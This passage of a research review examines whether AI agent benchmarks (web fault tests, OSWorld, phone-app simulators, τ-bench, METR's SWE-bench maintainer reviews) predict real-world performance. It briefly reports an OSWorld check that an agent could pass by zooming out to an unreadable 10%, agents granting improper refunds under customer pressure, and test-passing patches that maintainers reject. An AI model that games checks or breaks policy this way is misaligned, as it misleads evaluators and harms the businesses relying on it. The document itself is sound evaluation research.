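| Distorted layout | Eight models | 53.9% | 45.8% | 15% |
| Pop-ups | Eight models | 53.9% | 43.0% | 20% |
| Design 5 instead of 6 | Five models reading text | 22.9% | 18.0% | 22% |
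| Announced double-clicks | Eight models | 53.9% | 31.3% | 42% |
| Design 5 instead of 6 | Three models using labelled screenshots | 15.9% | 9.0% | 43% |
| Unannounced double-clicks | Eight models | 53.9% | 26.2% | 51% |
| Server error | GPT-4o | 12–42% | 5–30% | 29–58% |
| Network error | GPT-4o | 12–42% | 2–5% | 70–95% |

The largest losses come from conditions that are rare on the real web. Few sites require double-clicks, and most pages load. The effect on an agent's overall success depends on how often it meets the fault:

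$$\text{share of passes lost} = q \times s,$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks in which the fault occurs and $s$ is the share of passes the agent loses on those tasks. On WebArena, network errors cost the agent 70% of its passes. If one task in 20 had such an error, the overall loss would be $0.05 \times 0.70 = 3.5\%$ of its passes, and its score would fall from 12.4% to about 12.0%. Cluttered designs may matter more in practice, because an agent meets them on many of the sites it visits. None of the experiments measures how often these faults occur on live sites, so their results can't be added up to predict a live score.

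Two other benchmarks could measure such effects, but the comparisons haven't been published. *WebPageBench* can replace a single control on a page, for example by swapping a pop-up calendar for a box where the agent types the date. The site records the same event either way, so the task and the check don't change. It has 87 such variants, made from 25 original tasks, but its published scores combine the variants with the originals. Separating them would give a more precise result than TimeWarp's, because TimeWarp changes a site's whole design at once.

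*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built pop-ups, cookie notices and delays into a set of 934 tasks but didn't test agents on the same tasks without them, so it doesn't measure how these faults affect scores. Its scores by difficulty level don't isolate the effect either, because they compare different tasks. It did run the same tasks with and without screenshots, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.9% with screenshots and page code but 59.2% with the code alone. This is compatible with TimeWarp's finding that agents did worse with labelled screenshots instead of text, since an agent may do best with both.

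None of these experiments isolates the effect of bot defences, which were a major obstacle in the live WebHarbor and ClawBench tests. The WebVoyager runs with injected faults used live sites, but any bot defences there could affect the runs with and without faults alike, so comparing the two doesn't measure the defences' effect. A proxy could insert a CAPTCHA page, but real defences may also react to how a visitor types and moves the mouse, which a fixed page can't imitate. The experiments also leave out real payments, one-time codes, personalised pages, and prices or stock that change during a task.

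## OSWorld and AppSim-Bench: desktops and phone apps

There is much less evidence that mocked tests predict real-world success on computers and phones than on websites. OSWorld, the best-known desktop benchmark, runs real software on a virtual machine, while AppSim-Bench runs simulated copies of phone apps. No published study appears to have tested the same agents on either benchmark and on people's own devices. A small experiment did compare a different phone simulator with a real phone, and scores on the real phone were only 2 to 4 points lower.

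### Real software and staged tasks

*OSWorld* has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that use Google Drive. Each task gives the agent an instruction and an Ubuntu Linux computer with the necessary files in place. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard through short Python commands and works in programs such as Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The operating system and programs are real, but the benchmark's developers chose the tasks and prepared the files and accounts. Unlike a computer in everyday use, the machine doesn't hold years of old documents, and nobody needs it to keep working after the task.

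In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells are too big to click. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the zoom level is below 260%. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the whole benchmark, points out that an agent could zoom out to an unreadable 10% and still pass. In another task, the user asks for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script fails any agent that doesn't also set both times to noon, which the user never mentioned.

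Most of the tasks are short. The median task takes at least six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and the people who first tried the tasks needed a median of two minutes. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions.

### What an OSWorld score measures

One of Epoch AI's reviewers sorted every task, and a second checked a random sample.

| Type of task | Share of OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Needs only a terminal, where the agent types commands | about 15% |
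| Meant for the graphical interface, but scripts can replace much of the clicking | about 30% |
| Relies on live data from the internet | about 10% |
| Has a serious error in the instruction or the check | about 10% |
| Impossible on purpose, to see whether the agent reports this | about 8% |

Almost half of the tasks therefore need little or no use of the graphical interface. In one, the agent must fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of Python can do. A user who wants the cells filled won't mind if the agent uses a script. But a company whose booking system has no scripting tools needs an agent that can click through it, and a high OSWorld score is weaker evidence that an agent can do this.

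The official results suggest that running code helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% using only the graphical interface and 81.5% in Pointer, an agent framework that can run code, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Pointer may differ in other ways, so code may not explain the whole gain.

Many instructions are also ambiguous. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a fair task. They didn't count the ambiguous tasks, but they argue that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the benchmark, because people completed 72% of the original tasks. That limit is too low if people sometimes guessed correctly what an ambiguous instruction meant, and the reviewers found that a reasonable guess often matched the expected answer.

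Ubuntu and LibreOffice are much less common in offices than Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI doesn't consider this a serious problem, and suspects OSWorld might even understate what agents can do on the more popular systems, because developers have more reason to train on those.

### OSWorld-Verified and current scores

Some failures on the original benchmark had nothing to do with the agent. In July 2025, the developers released a repaired version after about ten people had spent two months on some 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the main repairs:

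- **Websites.** Some sites had changed their layout or started to block agents. The team rewrote checks that depended on a page's code, routed some traffic through proxies and replaced a few heavily protected sites, such as SeatGeek, with similar ones.
- **Valid answers.** One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The check now accepts the result whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them.
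- **Starting conditions.** LibreOffice could take a minute to open on a new cloud machine. If a setup script tried to place the cursor before the document had loaded, the task began in the wrong state.

The team also moved the tests to Amazon's cloud, where 50 machines can run at once. Before that, an agent's score could depend on how fast the tester's computer was.

These changes, like repairs to live web benchmarks, make it hard to compare scores over time, because some of the agents' apparent progress may come from better tasks. XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the checks and rewrote instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update had changed most of the instructions and that about another 10% had changed since.

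Most of the increase is real, though, because it is so large. The best model in the original 2024 paper completed 12.24% of the tasks. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4%, and an agent framework from the company Intelligence Indeed led with 90.2%. If close to 10% of the tasks still have serious errors, the order of the top agents may depend partly on how they do on those tasks. Most of the scores also come from a single run. With 361 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance.

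*cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified. But the human score of 72% comes from the original tasks, and people would probably do better on the repaired ones too.

The step limit affects scores more than most differences between leading models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. A company that stops its agents early to save money should expect a success rate closer to the lower score.

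XLANG Lab has since released *OSWorld2.0*, a separate and harder benchmark with 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. The tasks are much closer in length to real office work, but they are still staged.

One way to make the tasks less artificial is to let users supply them. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system in which users submit their own tasks, two agents attempt each one at the same time, and users vote for the better result without knowing which agent produced it. The paper reports no measurements yet. The agents would also run on newly created virtual machines, so the votes couldn't show how well the agents work on a person's own computer. Kovuru and Jannu both work for Coasty, whose own agent is listed at 82.8% on the OSWorld leaderboard.

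### Simulated copies of phone apps

Many commercial phone apps detect virtual phones and won't run on them. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) uses physical phones for this reason, and reports that virtual ones also often crash or can't log in to accounts. But on a physical phone, advertisements, recommendations and account settings change between runs.

In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated apps instead. They wrote 557 tasks for copies of 17 everyday apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Uber Eats and WhatsApp. Coding agents wrote the apps from screenshots and specifications, and people tested and corrected them. The copy of Uber Eats took 23 rounds of corrections across ten pages. Before each task, the harness resets the app to the same starting data. Afterwards, a script checks the app's final state, the agent's answer, or both.

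Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 agents, at 50.27%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within four tasks of it. Opus completed 59% of the tasks that a person can do in five steps or fewer, but 28% of those that need at least 11.

There are 159 tasks that no agent solved. One of these asks for the total price of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon shopping cart. The correct answer is 3,118.98, and every agent gave a lower total, probably because none of them looked through the whole cart. An agent that stops scrolling too early would make the same mistake in the real app.

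### Evidence that the copies are faithful

Feng and colleagues showed matching screens from the real and simulated apps to seven people and asked them which was real. The viewers could also answer "undecided".

| | Screenshots | Sequences of screens |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 510 | 255 |
| Undecided | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Took the simulation for the real app, when they chose | 19.0% | 15.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the visual fidelity is high. The copies do look similar to the real apps, but people can often tell them apart, especially after seeing several screens in a row. Viewers who made a choice were right 81% of the time on screenshots and 85% on sequences, compared with the 50% expected if the copies were indistinguishable. If the undecided viewers had guessed at random, about 67% of all answers would have been correct for screenshots and 72% for sequences.

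The second piece of evidence concerns pages that the developers left out. An agent that opens one sees a message that the page is under development. This might help the agent by showing at once that it has gone the wrong way, whereas in the real app it might continue further. To see how much this could matter, Feng and colleagues checked 654 runs by three agents on six apps. In 28 runs (4.28%), the agent reached such a message and still completed the task.

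They describe this as at most 4.28% of measured success, but 4.28% is the share of all 654 runs, including failures. If the three agents did about as well on these six apps as on the whole benchmark, they succeeded in roughly 220 runs, and the 28 cases would be about 13% of those successes. That is still an upper limit, because some of the agents would have recovered without the message. GPT-5 had 16 of the 28 cases, so without the message its score of about 33% would fall by at most 7.3 points.

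This limit covers only the missing pages. Feng and colleagues also left out live feeds, personalised recommendations, slow networks and loading failures, and didn't measure how much these would change the scores.

### Why looking real isn't enough

Visual fidelity is how closely a copy resembles the original. Predictive validity depends on whether agents succeed and fail in the copy as they do in the original, which screenshots can't show. Two copies of Uber Eats could have identical screens, but one might always keep the user logged in while the other lets the login expire at checkout, as sometimes happens in real apps. People comparing screenshots would rate the copies the same, but agents would probably score lower on the second because they have to deal with the expired login.

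A copy with the wrong icons could also predict success well if agents struggled with the same tasks in the copy and the original app. The TimeWarp experiments with different page designs showed that appearance affects agents that work from screenshots, but it is only one factor in whether they succeed at a task.

A paired comparison, like the one between WebHarbor's replicas and live websites, would test this directly. Testers would choose AppSim-Bench tasks they can safely undo, such as adding an item to a cart, and set up real accounts to match the simulated ones. They would then run several agents on both versions under the same conditions. Feng and colleagues did not run such a test, and they write that real-world studies are still needed.

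### One model on a simulated and a physical phone

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *MobileGym*, using their own simulator with copies of 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. They aimed to reproduce how apps respond to an agent's actions, not every visual detail. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in the simulator, then ran it on 59 tasks both there and on a Redmi phone with the real apps.

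| | Simulator | Physical phone | Level gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% | 1.7 |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% | 3.8 |

On the phone, the model kept 95% of its improvement from training. In one task, the trained model got past an obstacle that hadn't appeared in training. A Reddit community required a label on every post, and the "Post" button stayed grey until the user chose one. The untrained model kept tapping the grey button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, then chose a label and finished the task.

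The small gaps are uncertain because each phone score comes from a single run of 59 tasks. With so few tasks, the 72.9% score has a standard error of almost 6 points, and the true gap after training could be zero or more than 10 points.

The simulator also made some tasks harder. On tasks that required an answer to a question, the agent had to enter it in a special form in the simulator, but could simply state it on the phone. On 19 such tasks, the trained model scored 71.1% in the simulator and 73.7% on the phone. If all 19 were among the 59, its scores on the other 40 would be about 79% and 72.5%, a gap of about 7 points, compared with about 4 across all 59.

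The choice of tasks limits the result further. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one version of the model had passed at least twice in four simulated runs, and dropped eight that they couldn't safely or fairly reproduce on the phone. They also tried 15 of the 189 tasks that both versions usually failed in the simulator, and both failed all 15 on the phone. That is reassuring, but a true success rate of 18% would still produce no successes in 15 attempts about one time in 20. Because they tested only two versions of one small model, the experiment can't show whether the simulator ranks different models correctly.

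### Other scores from physical phones

More models have scores from physical phones, but on different tasks. In *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, Cao, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on RealMobile, which has 100 tasks in 14 live apps. They list the results next to scores on AndroidWorld, an older benchmark that runs mostly system tools and simple open-source apps on a virtual phone. The table adds scores from the two simulators for models that also have them.

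| Model | AndroidWorld | MobileGym | AppSim-Bench | RealMobile (physical phones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 58.8% | 49.6% | 85.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | | 52.0% | | 80.0% |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% | | | 72.0% |
| Seed 1.8 | 70.7% | | 32.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 50.3% | 60.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | | | 33.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6% | 15.1% | | 26.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 77.6% | | | 21.0% |
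| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7% | 15.4% | | 16.0% |

AndroidWorld scores predicted RealMobile scores poorly. Across the 11 agents with both scores, some of which aren't in the table, AndroidWorld scores were 39 points higher on average. The Spearman correlation was 0.29, and the MMRV was 0.22. UI-Venus-1.5-30B was 7 points ahead of Seed 1.8 on AndroidWorld but 44 points behind it on RealMobile.

Other differences besides the physical phones could also explain this. More than half of the RealMobile tasks involve several apps, and the apps are popular Chinese ones that some models may handle better than others do. Xiaomi also built RealMobile and trained its own model, Xiaomi-GUI-0, on physical phones, so that model's strong result is unsurprising. Without Xiaomi-GUI-0, the correlation falls to 0.05.

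By contrast, the three models with scores on both AppSim-Bench and RealMobile did 10 to 35 points better on RealMobile's physical phones, presumably because AppSim-Bench has harder tasks or a less suitable harness. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within a point of each other on AppSim-Bench but 25 points apart on RealMobile, so a buyer choosing between them for work on a phone would learn little from the simulated scores.

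## τ-bench: simulated customers against real people

Most benchmarks for customer-service agents use a language model to simulate the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% of the same tasks with simulated customers. But τ-bench also has errors that lower agents' scores. Half of its airline tasks are faulty, and excluding them nearly doubles the share of tasks that agents pass in all five of five attempts.

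### How τ-bench works

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce one from the shop. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The test works like this:

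1. The simulated customer receives these wishes as a private instruction. The agent receives the shop's written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a mocked database.
2. The two exchange messages. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order and check that the policy allows the change.
3. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the single final state that counts as correct.
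4. If the customer needed some information, such as the size of a refund, the grader also searches the agent's messages for it.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

### Success in all of k attempts

A company wants its agent to handle the same request correctly every time, so τ-bench also measures consistency. Its measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, the estimate is

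$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n_i}{k}.$$

For each task, this is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that passes a task in four of five attempts scores 80% for $k=1$, 60% for $k=2$ (6 of the 10 possible pairs) and 0% for $k=5$.

The first two rows of this table give Sierra's results for two 2024 models on the shop tasks, from its *tau-bench* page. The last row shows how Claude's score would have fallen if Claude had been equally likely to succeed on every task.

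| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if all tasks were equally hard | 69.2% | 47.9% | 33.1% | 22.9% |

Claude's score fell by a third when it had to pass a task on all four attempts instead of one, but it would have fallen by two-thirds if every task had been equally difficult. Claude must have passed some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. That is better for a company than failures spread evenly over all requests, because it may be able to send the difficult kinds of request to its staff.

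Newer models do much better on single attempts. Sierra puts the best text-based agents of early 2026 at about 85%.

### 451 people in the customer's role

Zhou and colleagues had three people attempt each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The participants, who lived in the United States, read the task and typed to the agent in a chat window. The agent was always GPT-5.2. For comparison, 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks. Twenty-seven were general-purpose models, and four had extra training to imitate users or people.

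The simulated customers were wordier and more polite. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

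The agent succeeded more often with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models than with real people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", because they supply information early and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

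In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a real customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its results matched theirs less closely than before.

Language models also rated the conversations more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

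People often disagreed with τ-bench's grader too. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. At a pass rate of 63.6%, that comes to about 230 disagreements in 495 conversations. Some of these may be correct refusals, which the grader passes but a customer may not count as success. Customers can also misjudge whether a task succeeded. They may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong version of a product, or they may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

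### Calibration error

A comparison of averages can miss errors that cancel out. Both Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues therefore group the tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert s_b - h_b\rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. (Seshadri and colleagues weight the groups by the number of human conversations instead.)

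Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. With simulated customers, the agent passes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With people, it passes 70% and 40%. The average is 55% both times, so the level gap is zero, but the calibration error is

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20 \text{ points}.$$

The formula leaves out the direction of each difference, so it can't show whether the simulation makes the agent look better or worse. Chance also raises the error above zero. Zhou and colleagues got an error of about 8 points when they compared their groups of human participants with one another. Most of that is probably chance, since each difficulty group has only about 33 tasks on average.

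By this measure, some simulated customers did well. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest at 8.1, which is no worse than the difference between two groups of people. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had one of the lowest scores on a 100-point index that combines behaviour, outcomes and ratings, with 60.3 against 92.7 for people. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like a person in conversation, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. As with replicas of phone apps, a more realistic simulation did not necessarily predict success better.

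### Other comparisons with people

Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller difference in averages. They used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shop tasks, chosen so that it passed exactly half of its runs with a simulated customer. With people in the United States as customers, it passed 45.2%. The differences were larger within groups of tasks. With people, GPT-4o passed 30.8% of runs on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% on those it had passed three times out of five.

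Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderate ones. The way they chose the tasks explains part of this. With only five runs per task, some tasks probably had no passes by chance. If all true success rates were equally common, tasks with no passes in five runs would average about 14% in new runs, and tasks with three passes about 57%. That accounts for almost half of the difference on the hardest tasks but very little of the difference on moderate ones. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could also have a large effect.

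The simulation also predicted success better for some groups of customers than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. With adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, it succeeded 43% to 46% of the time.

The success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. With the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, it was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies that use different simulated customers could therefore report τ-bench scores about 9 points apart for identical agents.

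Real people may have made the agents look worse than they would in actual use. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of these mistakes are realistic, because actual customers also misunderstand questions. But the participants were acting out someone else's request, and someone returning their own air purifier is less likely to forget which one it is. Zhou and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to discard poor role-playing, which should reduce this problem but may also have removed some realistically confused customers.

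The gap is larger for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of an illness. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ before naming the conditions that might be responsible and choosing what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient.

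| | Simulated patients | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out important information. The simulated patient also had the advantage of GPT-4o's medical knowledge, although its instructions said it had none. This mattered because the simulated patient gave the final answer that the researchers scored. The customer's knowledge matters less in τ-bench, because the agent makes the changes that the grader checks.

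Bean and colleagues also found that simulated results poorly predicted which of the ten illnesses people would find difficult. When choosing a course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on illnesses where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. Simulated and human scores for naming a condition showed no relationship, although ten illnesses are too few to rule out a modest one.

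### Faulty tasks and mistakes by the simulated customer

Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite error by reading the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, especially those where better models did relatively worse, and compared the agents' actions with the policy and the answer key. They judged 25 tasks faulty:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
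| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instruction is ambiguous | 8 | It doesn't say which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grader is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

On average, the models succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the 50 tasks. The rate was 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so it must have been about 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones.

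The correction may be too generous, because Kirgis and colleagues looked only for failures that should have been passes, and an answer key can also pass an agent that did the wrong thing. But the main result has independent support. A team at Amazon flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, 20 of which are also on the list of 25. Princeton now warns on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page that 24 tasks have known problems, and links to a version without them. Sierra has since added many corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks as part of τ³-bench, released in March 2026. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with wrong tests.

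Most of these faults have nothing to do with the simulated customer. In three of the 25 tasks, the description attributes the fault to the customer's behaviour: the customer books a new flight, confuses the direction of a flight, or cancels when it should ask for a certificate. If agents passed those three tasks as often as the tasks without faults, the average would rise by about 2 points. Even if all eight ambiguous tasks counted against the simulated customer, fixing them would add about 6 of the 19 points.

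However, a list of faulty tasks misses random mistakes, which can spoil one attempt at a sound task but not the next. For *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had people check 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer.

| Setting | Conversations | Any customer mistake | Mistake that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
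| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In the new telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and can check the signal or switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The phone's state limits what the customer can plausibly report, which probably explains why there were fewer mistakes.

Random mistakes by the simulated customer lower the consistency score the most. If the customer spoils 13% of attempts at random, a perfect agent would score 87% on single attempts but succeed in all of five attempts only $0.87^5 \approx 50\%$ of the time. Some of the inconsistency that τ-bench attributes to agents may therefore come from the simulated customer.

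### Failures that the score doesn't distinguish

In 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language-model judge to find runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on succeeding five times out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

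The database check counts both wrongly refusing a request and wrongly paying out money as failures, but the wrong payout may cost the airline more. Wrong payouts could also become more common after launch, once customers learn that persistence works. Customer ratings might not reveal the problem, since the people who got the refunds might be very satisfied.

### When the simulated customer raises or lowers a score

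The two errors can happen on the same benchmark and partly cancel out. If the simulated customer makes success impossible in a share $e$ of conversations, and the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of the others, its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,p.$$

With $e = 13\%$, the agent would have to succeed in more than 73% of the unspoiled conversations to score above the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues measured with people. A score close to 63.6% could therefore come from a simulated customer that is too helpful in most conversations and spoils the rest.

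A simulated customer is most likely to raise the score when the hard part of the job is getting clear information from a person, or when its own knowledge can make up for a poor answer, as in the medical experiment. It is most likely to lower the score when the instruction is long and conditional, when a weak model plays the customer, or when the agent has to succeed several times in a row. Lowered scores should become a bigger problem as agents improve, because a very good agent gains little from an easy customer but still fails whenever the customer makes success impossible.

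None of this shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each study tested people with only one model. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Reading the logs of failed conversations can uncover a simulated customer's mistakes, but it can't replace that check, since a conversation that went well only because the customer was unusually clear looks like any other success.

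## METR's maintainer reviews: patches that pass tests but would not be merged

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has twice compared coding agents' test results with people's judgments of whether the patches were ready to merge. *Research Update*, a pilot from August 2025, found that none of the 15 AI patches reviewed was ready to merge. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that project maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches they reviewed, all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests, compared with 68% of the human-written reference patches.

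### A pilot with 18 issues

In the pilot, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. METR took the issues from its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

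One issue asked for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The developer who wrote the original function also wrote 26 tests for it. The agent never saw these tests, but its version had to pass them.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random and judged whether the project could merge the result without much further work. They left out runs in which the agent had found the original developer's solution on GitHub. Four of the 15 patches they reviewed had passed the tests.

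| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole job. METR's staff made these estimates by comparing the agent's patch with the developer's, and they describe the estimates as very rough.

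The result of zero is imprecise because only four of the patches had passed the tests. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, four failures in a row would still happen about one time in 16. All four patches also lacked adequate tests of their own. Some reviewers might forgive that, but each patch had at least two other problems that still made it unfit to merge.

Both projects are large and strict about documentation and style. A small team with looser standards might have merged some of the same patches.

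### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

The 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for faulty tests. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The reference patches averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the pilot.

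The review worked like this:

1. METR took patches from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models, and removed leftover debugging files.
2. It uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue.
3. The maintainers reviewed the patches in rounds, with at most one patch per issue in each round. They knew that some came from people, but not which ones.
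4. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes. They also gave the main reason for a rejection and estimated how far the patch had got towards a mergeable one, from 0% to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 reference patches. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Of the AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and a valid fix had failed the tests for only one issue. The maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed from round to round, which suggests that seeing the same issue repeatedly did not make them stricter or more lenient.

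### The reference-patch baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although the projects had merged all of them. They rated the reference patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of them at least 80% of the way, so most of the rejected patches must have been close. METR therefore attributes many of the rejections to differences of opinion about finishing touches. One maintainer may ask for a clearer name or a simpler structure where another would not.

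A maintainer who turns down good human work will turn down good AI work too. To correct for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the baseline:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an accepted patch}}{0.68}.$$

Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues, its patches pass the tests on 60, and maintainers accept 24. The unadjusted level gap is $60 - 24 = 36$ points. Maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches, so the agent's adjusted maintainer score is $24/0.68 \approx 35\%$. The test score stays at 60% because all the reference patches pass the tests, so the adjusted gap is about 25 points.

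Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share of good patches among the 60 would be $(0.40-0.10)/(0.68-0.10) \approx 52\%$, or about 31 patches instead of 35. The true gap would then be larger than the adjusted one.

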